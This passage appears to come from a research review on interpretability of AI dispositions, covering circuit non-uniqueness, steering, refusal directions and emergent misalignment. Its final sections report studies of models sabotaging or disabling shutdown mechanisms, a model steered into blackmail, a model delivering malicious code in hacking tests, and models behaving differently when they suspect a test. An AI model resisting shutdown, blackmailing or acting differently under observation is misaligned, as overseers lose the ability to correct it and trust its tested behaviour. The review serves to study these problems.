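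A second XOR network in the study shows how one circuit can have so many interpretations. One of its neurons is least active when the inputs differ, more active when both are 0, and most active when both are 1. If we set the threshold between "off" and "on" at 0.151, the neuron represents "the inputs are equal", but at 0.397 it represents "both inputs are 1". The rest of the circuit has a consistent interpretation either way.

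Some of the other competing explanations barely differ. "Not the first" and "neither" count as different gates even when the only case that would distinguish them can never occur in the network. The totals therefore overstate how much the explanations differ, but "equal" and "both 1" are clearly different claims about what a neuron computes.

Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

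By contrast, training a network to compute several logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations for each gate, probably because the network had less spare capacity. Adding a fifth or sixth gate made no significant difference. The reduction gives some hope for language models, which learn a vast number of tasks.

Tiny networks trained on logic gates are very different from transformers trained on text. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers. Those layers were again only three neurons wide, so the result is better evidence that the problem occurs with realistic data than that it occurs in large networks.

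### Alternatives in language models

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that large models will also have several circuits for the same task, with little overlap between them. The proof assumes that, close to a given input, each connection adds a separate contribution to the output. If four connections contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first and last together give the same total as the middle two. A large model has so many subsets of connections that some will inevitably give nearly the same total. When the model prefers its answer by a clear margin, nearly the same total is enough to produce the same answer. The weak point of the proof is its assumption that contributions are separate, because components often interact, as the experiments on backup heads showed.

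Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, searched for alternative mechanisms in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models were given questions that take two steps to answer, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate step to the right answer. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference on their own.

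This was common when the model had only a mild preference for the right answer (13 of 15 cases) and less common when the preference was strong (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between mild and strong after seeing some of the results. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so any few with a large enough combined effect will tip a close decision. For that reason I wouldn't call these subsets rival mechanisms, but a researcher who had found only one of them could easily have reported it as the circuit.

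In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero in a smaller model reduced its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. A second test ruled out the explanation that the 12 neurons carry information about the particular capital. Replacing their activations with values from other questions also had almost no effect, because these neurons have nearly the same activation on every question. They seem to supply a constant that the answer depends on. Yavuz's samples were small, but the second test takes little effort and would apply equally well to a supposed sycophancy circuit.

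The circuit found also depends on the size of the components used to describe it. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components vary little between examples of a task, but they overlap heavily with the circuits for unrelated tasks because they consist largely of the same MLP layers. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples. A stable "sycophancy circuit" made of whole layers may therefore have little to do with sycophancy in particular.

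### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Matching outputs is a weaker test than causal abstraction, which DAS relies on. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can pair each of the algorithm's variables with part of the network's internal state, so that changing the variable and changing the matching part always have the same effect.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It asks whether two pairs of objects are alike in being matched or mismatched. With four inputs that are each 0 or 1, a natural algorithm is:

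p = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0

q = 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0

answer = 1 if p = q, otherwise 0

Suppose we think a certain neuron stores p. We take (1, 1, 0, 0) as the base input, which makes p, q and the answer all 1, and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source input, which makes p 0. If we set p to 0 in the algorithm's run on the base input, its answer changes to 0. We then patch the neuron's activation from the source run into the base run and check whether the network's answer also changes to 0.

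This is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching where we use the algorithm to predict the network's answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of base and source pairs for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. If the network works like the algorithm and the neuron stores p, the IIA is 100%. If the neuron stores q instead, patching it gives the predicted answer for half of the 256 possible pairs, as we would expect by chance.

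Trained networks rarely keep a variable in one neuron, so researchers describe the hidden state in new coordinates, patch one or more of those, and convert the result back into a hidden state. This change of coordinates, called an alignment map, must be reversible. DAS, for example, searches among rotations. Geiger and others had earlier found that a small network trained on the matching task implements the algorithm above. They could not find the variables in separate groups of neurons, but they did find them after rotating the hidden state.

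### Any network, any algorithm

If the alignment map can be as complicated as we like, perfect IIA tells us nothing about how the network works. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some alignment map will then match any network perfectly to any algorithm, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are;
- different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer;
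- every layer has, for each possible output, some hidden state that would produce it;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own, with at least one left over in every layer;
- the network already gives the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs.

The proof relies mostly on the second and third assumptions. The second lets the map recover the whole input from any hidden state, and the third lets it produce any output. To see how they combine, suppose a model says "yes" whenever a prompt contains "am I right?" and ignores the user's opinion. In all our prompts, users include that phrase if and only if they give an opinion. Suppose we want to show that the model defers to the user's opinion, which is false.

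The hidden state determines the full prompt, so the map can work out whether the user gave an opinion and make that the first coordinate. The remaining coordinates record which prompt it was. We now patch the first coordinate from a prompt with an opinion into a prompt without one. No real prompt would produce this combination, so we can design the map to convert it into any unused hidden state, including one that makes the model say "yes". The model passes the test for deference with a perfect score, but only because the map has done the work. (The fifth assumption is needed for the case where we patch nothing, since the model and the algorithm must then already agree.)

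Sutter and colleagues think their assumptions are reasonable. They prove that the second holds for transformers with random initial weights, ignoring rounding, and acknowledge that the third can fail in theory.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, so they also tried to train such maps. On the matching task, a flexible non-linear map reached an IIA above 80% even for untrained networks. On the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", it reached 100% for untrained language models, which cannot do the task. The fifth assumption was false for these models, so false matches can occur in practice even when the proof's conditions don't hold. Training didn't always succeed. For an algorithm that starts by copying its first input, IIA stayed around 50%, perhaps because the map was not powerful enough.

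### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps, and the same experiments give this some support. The largest language model tested began to learn the naming task after about 3,000 training steps. A complex non-linear map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training, but a linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's actual ability. Sutter and colleagues say that this makes the linear map look more trustworthy, but that they can't justify the intuition formally.

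Restricting the search to linear maps is safe only if the model stores the relevant variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained language model represents non-linearly, though some features need several dimensions. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. If a model represented a user's confidence similarly, a linear search could miss it, while a more flexible search might find this variable even in a model that doesn't use it.

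Linear maps can also produce false matches, as several of the same researchers showed in a later paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). A parasite feature joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to another that controls the output, although the model does not connect the two.

Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, g and n. The first, g, is −1 if the subject of a sentence is "man" and 1 if it is "woman". The second, n, alone determines the verb, which is plural when n is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each. We can also describe this state with the coordinates u = g and w = n − g. For "man", u is −1 and w is 0. If we change u to 1, its value for "woman", and convert back, we get g = 1 and n = w + g = 1. The model now chooses a plural verb, which makes it look as if the subject's gender affects the verb.

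The researchers found such a map in the language model Pythia-1B, even though English has no such rule. Nobody would propose that rule, so the result is not much of a problem by itself. Their other main example, carrying the 1 in addition, is a mechanism that researchers had seriously proposed. In 27 + 64, the units add up to 11, so 1 carries to the tens. If a model stores the carry as a separate variable, patching in its value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

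Rotations had failed to find a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B. A map that first rotated the state and then applied a linear transformation to just two coordinates could control the answer as predicted. But removing those two dimensions from the model's state hardly changed its accuracy on two-digit addition, which fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't depend on the supposed variable, although self-repair might have hidden some of the damage. The model may still represent the carry in another, non-linear form.

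This is a wider problem than dormant pathways, because the direction that controls the output may be one the model uses on other inputs, so a patched state can look normal. The researchers recommend moving the state to many points in the two-dimensional space and recording the output at each. When they did this for ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, one direction separated the prompts and a perpendicular one changed the output. They also prove that rotations can produce parasites under stricter conditions, so restricting the map further makes false matches harder to find but doesn't rule them out.

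### Requiring an explanation to predict

Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter and colleagues' proof. They grant that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but they deny that every such match is a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in untested cases.

In their example, a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child uses the algorithm with p and q, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the same algorithm should work for pairs of arrows. If the child fails, we should conclude that the original explanation was too general. They cite similar results for language models. Linear methods for locating variables helped researchers predict whether a model would still answer correctly when a task was changed, for example by giving a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

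Sutter and colleagues' own experiments support this reply. When they trained an alignment map on one set of names and tested it on different names, IIA was low. But the test inputs have to differ enough from the training inputs, because the maps did well on new sentences that used the training names.

We still can't choose between algorithms that give the same answers by predicting what the model will answer. Llama is good at addition, so an account with a carry variable correctly predicts its answers to new two-digit sums, as does any other correct account of addition. The experiment that removed the two dimensions gave evidence about the mechanism beyond what those correct answers could provide.

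### Accepting more than one explanation

We could also stop expecting a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may find several explanations equally useful. For those who want more than prediction and control, Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and testing it against several different criteria. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because using one more neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

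*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method for estimating whether two models share an interpretation without first finding one for either. If such a method worked for dispositions, a developer could check whether retraining had changed the mechanism behind a model's agreement with users, even if they were unsure what that mechanism was.

### Which rivals matter for a disposition

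Not knowing which of several explanations is right does little harm to prediction if they all imply the same response to every possible trigger. For example, a model that always agrees with its user on yes-or-no questions might copy the user's answer, or it might work out its own answer and reverse it if the user disagrees. Either way, it gives the user's answer every time, even when the model has the facts wrong. These mechanisms are different causal bases for the same disposition.

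The difference would matter to a developer who wanted to remove the disposition. On the second account, if the developer deleted the signal that the user disagrees, the model would give its own answer. On the first account, there is no such signal to delete, and deleting the copied answer might leave the model without an answer. Further training could also affect the two mechanisms differently, which is one reason Geiger and colleagues want explanations to cover how a system learns as well as what it does now.

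The more serious rival explanations make the same predictions on every prompt in the test set and different predictions elsewhere. Suppose that in all our prompts, the only person who makes a claim about Australia's capital is the user. The model might be agreeing with whatever the user believes, or with whatever claim appears in the prompt. If a user then writes, "My brother says the capital is Sydney, but I think he's wrong. Is he right?", a model that agrees with its user will say no, and one that agrees with any claim in the prompt will say yes. These are different dispositions, and the second could make the model easy to mislead with a false statement in a document, even when the user doesn't believe the statement.

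Interchange interventions on the original prompts cannot distinguish the two explanations. "What the user believes" and "what the prompt claims" have the same value in every one of those prompts, so both explanations predict the same result for every patch and have the same IIA, whatever the model is doing. More prompts of the same kind won't help, but the sentence about the brother separates the two explanations.

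## Does a direction that controls a trait realise it?

Many studies of dispositions look for one direction in a model's internal states that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy or malice, without proposing an algorithm that could be tested. They then check whether pushing the states along that direction makes the model show more of the trait. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, counts a consistent change in behaviour as evidence that the representation influences the behaviour. That is fair, but a push can also produce a behaviour that normally has another cause, just as alcohol makes some shy people talkative even though most talkative people are sober.

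A direction is a lever on a behaviour if pushing along it produces the behaviour. To realise the trait, it has to do more. In ordinary use, the trigger must move the model's state along the direction, and that movement must lead to the behaviour. The causal basis is then in the weights that produce the movement and respond to it. Four checks help to tell a mere lever from a direction that the model itself uses:

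- whether the direction is active when the behaviour occurs naturally;
- whether removing it stops the behaviour;
- whether random directions of the same size have the same effect;
- what else changes.

### Finding a direction and pushing along it

The usual method compares two sets of prompts. For deference, a researcher could record the model's states when it gives in to mistaken users and when it corrects them, and subtract one average from the other:

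v = (average state when the model defers) − (average state when it corrects)

This difference of means picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the deferential replies are also warmer, v will partly represent warmth. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reduced this problem by having a model read the same reply after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Another option is to set v to the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature whose label fits the trait.

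Steering adds a multiple of v to the state h, with α setting the strength:

h′ = h + αv

Directional ablation removes whatever amount of v the state contains. If v̂ is v scaled to length 1, then:

h′ = h − (v̂ · h) v̂

Suppose the direction is v̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the state is h = (2, 1). The state contains 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units of v̂. Ablation turns it into (0.8, −0.6), which contains none. Steering along v̂ with α = 5 gives (5, 5), which contains 7 units, and α = −5 gives (−1, −3), which contains −3. Negative steering can therefore push a state well past zero, to a value the model might never reach without steering. Suppressing a behaviour this way doesn't show that the direction was producing it.

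Directions that distinguish two sets of prompts well don't always steer well. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no correlation between how far apart the two sets were and how well the resulting vector steered the model. On three of the four tasks in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), a standard steering vector pushed behaviour the wrong way at most layers. Failing to steer a model with a direction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

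### A push far larger than the model's own

Patching along a direction uses a value from another run, whereas researchers can choose any length for a steering vector. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested how much this difference matters.

The researchers first built a case where an edit does change the value the model computes from. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of that state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. When the researchers changed this bit inside the model and left the text alone, the model applied the next move to the changed value 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same dimension. When they also chose a different next move, the result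 changed to match, so the edit wasn't just favouring a particular answer.

They then tested ordinary steering vectors on two tasks: putting verbs into the past tense (with a Qwen model) and translating English into Spanish (with a Llama model). Each prompt contained worked examples, either correct or shuffled so that they no longer demonstrated the task. They built the vector from the average outputs of selected attention heads on correct prompts, then added it to the model's state on shuffled prompts. In the table below, 100% is the gain in the right answer's log-probability margin from copying the correct prompt's final-position states into the shuffled run at the chosen layer and every later one.

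| Change made at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Add the steering vector at its usual size | 54% | 82% |
| Add it at the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Copy in the state from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The natural change is the difference between the model's states on the correct and shuffled prompts. The usual steering vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the size of the natural change, the vector had almost no effect.

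Length alone doesn't explain the effect. In Llama, four other directions of the same length did little or made things worse. In Qwen, a random direction achieved 17.5%, but three directions related to this or another task achieved 61% to 67%, more than the vector intended for this task. A researcher who compared the Qwen vector only with random directions would have thought it much more specific than it was.

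These vectors control how the model performs the task but don't realise it, at least at the layers tested. Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, and they intervened only at the last position of the prompt, so the model may represent the task elsewhere. They studied tasks rather than traits, but the same comparison would be easy to make for a trait. For example, if the model's state moves 2 units along a deference direction when a user says Australia's capital is Sydney, the researcher should test a push of 2 units before drawing conclusions from a push of 50.

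### Refusal

Chat models decline many harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied this tendency in 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). For each model, they found a direction by taking the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked about the health benefits of yoga, one model replied that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests. However, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found that removing a direction of this kind left many refusals of incomplete or impossible requests in place (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2026).

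This is better evidence than the steering vectors in Shih and colleagues' tests. Arditi and colleagues added exactly the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests, so the size of the push was not arbitrary, though they applied it at every position in the text. Random directions also have much less effect. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates states within a plane instead of adding a vector, found that rotating within a random plane had little or no effect in five of six models.

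Later work gives less support to the claim that only a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal, in all the models it tested. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests with missing information and of questions that treat the model as human. The cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

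Yet all 11 directions had nearly the same effect. On Joad and colleagues' test set, Gemma-2-9B without steering refused half of the prompts it should refuse and half of the harmless ones. Steering with any of the directions at the reported strength raised these rates to at least 92% and 93%, respectively. Weaker steering also raised both rates together. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals. For example, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the one for questions that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't.

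In a model disposed to refuse harmful requests, harm triggers refusal. A steered model that refuses nearly everything does so whether or not the request is harmful, so steering mimics the disposition more than it strengthens it. Joad and colleagues' analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests that the 11 directions are interchangeable for steering because they share a core of refusal features, though each also has some specialised ones. Steering along any of them activates the core, regardless of what would normally activate it.

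Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent the trigger, harmfulness, and the manifestation, refusal, at different places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, the model's states cluster by whether the request is harmful, even if the model then complies. At the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, they cluster by whether the model will refuse. The harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but adding either one makes models refuse harmless requests.

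To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues followed each request by asking the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the only allowed answers. For a harmless request, such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The unchanged "No" is ambiguous, because the refusal direction might simply favour words like "No". In an example from their slides, the request is dangerous and adding the refusal direction changes the correct "Certainly" to "No", which suggests that it does favour such words.

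The refusal direction therefore seems to be a late part of how these models refuse, separate from the judgement that a request is harmful. Retraining models to accept harmful requests barely changed their internal representation of harm, so a developer who monitored only that representation would have missed the change in disposition. Monitoring only refusal wouldn't tell the developer what triggers it.

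### Broad misalignment after narrow training

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the mechanism in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of the 2.1 million features in a sparse autoencoder, they picked the 1,000 whose activation rose most after the bad training. They steered the original model with each and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making it incoherent.

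The strongest is a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering GPT-4o towards it makes the model answer like a cartoonish villain, and steering misaligned versions away from it suppresses their misalignment.

The feature is also active when the behaviour occurs naturally. The rise in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. However, its activation also rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning. It also means that some extra activation is not enough to produce the behaviour, at least on the 44 test prompts.

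Steering doesn't reproduce all the effects of the training. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, and no single feature produced the same mixture of bad behaviours as any of the trained models.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models and compared the results with random features. They chose 126 features for their meaning and for how much training had changed their activation, and 20% of these could induce misalignment. In the three models with reported averages, the chosen features produced on average at most 2.2% to 4.6% misaligned answers, compared with 0.06% to 0.2% for random features from the same pool. A feature's meaning therefore matters, although most features with a suitable label did not induce misalignment.

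Steering with the strongest feature, which was in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, whereas the bad training made at most 35% misaligned. Steering can have a larger effect than the natural cause, so the size of its effect doesn't show how much the natural behaviour depends on the feature. How much training changed a feature's activation didn't predict how well the feature steered the model.

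The features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently suppress it across the three kinds of bad training data. However, steering Gemma 2 towards a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment after training on bad medical data from 27.5% to 1.25%, even though a shortage of polite hedging is unlikely to have caused the misalignment.

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) derive persona vectors from a description of a trait in ordinary language. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method turns this description into a difference of means, which developers can use for monitoring as well as steering. For malice, this is the difference between the mean states of a model with an "evil" system prompt and one with a kind prompt. Chen and colleagues found that bad training in a narrow domain shifts a model's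 persona broadly, which could account for emergent misalignment.

But a model that training has made malicious may differ from one that is playing a villain. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between each test prompt and the bad training data in the original model's internal states. Across four models trained on insecure code, malice decreased with distance (average correlation −0.75). With an evil system prompt, the average was only −0.08, although the two correlations were almost equal in Olmo-3.1-32B. In most of these models, the two kinds of malice had different triggers, so a vector from role-play may be a poor guide to what training has changed.

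If a single direction were behind all emergent misalignment, removing it should help whatever the training data was. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models with different bad training had similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues found something close to this for medical and financial advice (0.77), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated (−0.04). They then ablated directions in an Olmo model that had learned from bad medical advice:

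| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| The one from the insecure-code version | 15.28% |

The model's own direction passes the removal test fairly well, though some misalignment remained. Removing the other version's direction more than tripled the misalignment. That direction may overlap with something that limits misalignment in the medical version, but the experiment doesn't show what.

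A shared direction could also come from different components in each model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads that move the state along it in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Three heads were in the top five for every version. The researchers then replaced each version's top five heads' outputs with those the original model would have produced on the same text:

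| Training data | Before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The figures are shares of misaligned answers. The replacements give better evidence about the normal mechanism than steering does, because they are values that a real model produces and they undo part of what the training changed. The effect on the medical version was much weaker, and all the figures come from nine prompts. All three datasets consist of advice, so the overlap is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that insecure code leads to a different direction.

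Nadaf studied where the disposition comes from. He found a small persona subspace (a set of several directions) in Qwen2.5-14B before any bad training. Adding it to the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. When he removed it from the model's states throughout the bad training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, which may be the only reason it didn't become broadly misaligned.

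Editing the weights after training didn't remove the disposition. In the sharpest of three attempts, the misalignment returned at the same steering strength as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the internal pattern re-formed in the subspace the edit had cleared. The subspace appears to be one place where the disposition shows up in the model's states, and the edited weights can still produce the pattern.

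*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* studied weights instead of directions. It removed selected weights and found that producing harmful content depends on a compact set of weights that is shared across kinds of harm and distinct from those that support harmless abilities. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, since models could share such weights and still represent their misalignment along different directions.

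### Emotion concepts

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), steering made a model express the intended emotion in 91% of test cases. That is good control over tone, but it doesn't show control over what the model does, because a model can write an angry paragraph without treating anyone worse.

Some evidence doesn't show even a change in tone. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in all nine models it tested, but its main table shows how much the emotion's own activation rose. Steering along an emotion's direction should raise that activation whether or not the model acts differently. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even an accurate probe shows only that information about an emotion is present, not that steering along the probe's direction will change the output.

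Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes a test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers steered it with several features related to desperation. These features looked alike by the usual standards, which are the texts that activate them most and the words they promote, but only one of them made the model blackmail.

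The features differed in their connections to later features. The effective one led to features for acting on desperation, and the others led to features for discussing it. The researchers had seen the same pattern in a harmless example. Two features were active when a model answered that grass is green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other left it unchanged. That second feature led to colour codes, and inhibiting it changed the model's answer about the code for green.

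To see whether connections help in general, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the score is the right feature's position on a scale from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so guessing would average 0.5:

| What Opus 4.7 saw about each feature | Average position |
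|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With four candidates, an improvement from 0.457 to 0.355 would move the right feature from position 2.4 to 2.1 on average. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample. Even so, the usual descriptions barely beat guessing at identifying which feature matters. This undermines the common practice of finding an active feature labelled "desperation" and inferring that desperation is influencing what the model does.

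The blackmail result passes one of the four checks better than most studies do. It compares the feature with others that have almost the same description, which is stricter than comparing it with random directions, and those other features had no effect. But steering may also have changed whether Haiku treated the scenario as a test. And because Haiku refused to blackmail without steering, the example can't show whether the feature is active during unsteered blackmail, or whether removing it would stop the model. The result shows that steering the feature can make Haiku 4.5 blackmail. To show that desperation ever leads a model to blackmail without steering, researchers would need to start with a model that already does so.

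## Can internal evidence tell a bad disposition from confusion or test awareness?

Researchers have investigated several cases in which a model misbehaved without any steering. The dispute is usually over whether the model has a bad disposition, misunderstood its situation, or acted as it did because it noticed a test. Most of the progress has come from changing the model's input and rerunning it. Internal evidence has so far added little that is firm, but it bears on whether a model internally represents one thing while writing another, which reruns can't settle.

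### Resisting shutdown

Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged a mechanism that was about to shut them down. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, it saw a message that the next request would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when its instructions told it to comply.

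This could be self-preservation. It could also be confusion about priorities, because the same user wanted the problems solved and the shutdown allowed. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda compared the two explanations in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They began with the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before acting. When the model had been warned about the shutdown and still didn't comply, it always wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. They then varied the set-up, with 1,000 runs of each version:

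| What the model read | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

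A run counted as compliant only if the model's next action was to request another problem. Trying to save its results or read a file counted as noncompliance, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The third version also included an instruction to keep requesting problems, because the model had sometimes tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing. That instruction may account for part of the rise from 84% to 100%.

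A strong survival drive should have been visible when the model read that it was about to be wiped, but it wasn't. o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference for survival could remain, but argue that wording has too large an effect in this environment for anyone to measure it.

Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance without eliminating it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their environment, and it worked less well than their own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, likewise found that behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in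 the user's message.

A critic commenting on the Google DeepMind study thought "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis. The critic argued that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, and that a model might work this out and act on it unless an explicit instruction outweighs it. If so, the clarified prompt only masks the tendency, and developers can't write a prompt against every harmful step that happens to be useful. Someone replied that this kind of reasoning about the task at hand is different from a general drive to survive, and that it explains all the results.

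In the version in the last row of the table, the model had no unfinished work and complied every time. That version had no special instruction that could have masked a tendency to resist, so the trigger seems to be a shutdown that interrupts a task. A tendency to resist such shutdowns is still a disposition, and possibly a dangerous one in an agent that always has unfinished work, but it gives us no reason to expect resistance once the work is done.

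Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a later experiment in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a good history. The prompts didn't stress the importance of completing any goal, so such emphasis can't explain the behavior. To establish a protective disposition, someone would still have to vary the history and the instructions, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda varied theirs.

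The researchers work on an interpretability team, but they reached their result without examining activations. They formed a hypothesis from Gemini's written reasoning and tested it by changing the prompts. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance warning, that reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. With the warning, there were far fewer non-compliant runs, but the same possibility came up in 89% of them. Much of the remaining resistance may have occurred because the model interpreted getting around the shutdown as part of its task.

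### Good conduct in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, whether or not the model mentions it. It can make good behavior in a test hard to interpret, because the model might have behaved differently if it hadn't noticed the test.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). AISI gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders who had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. The rates for three later Anthropic models were 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5.

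Anthropic may have trained the disposition away, but the later models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment (whether they stay within the limits they have been given). Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

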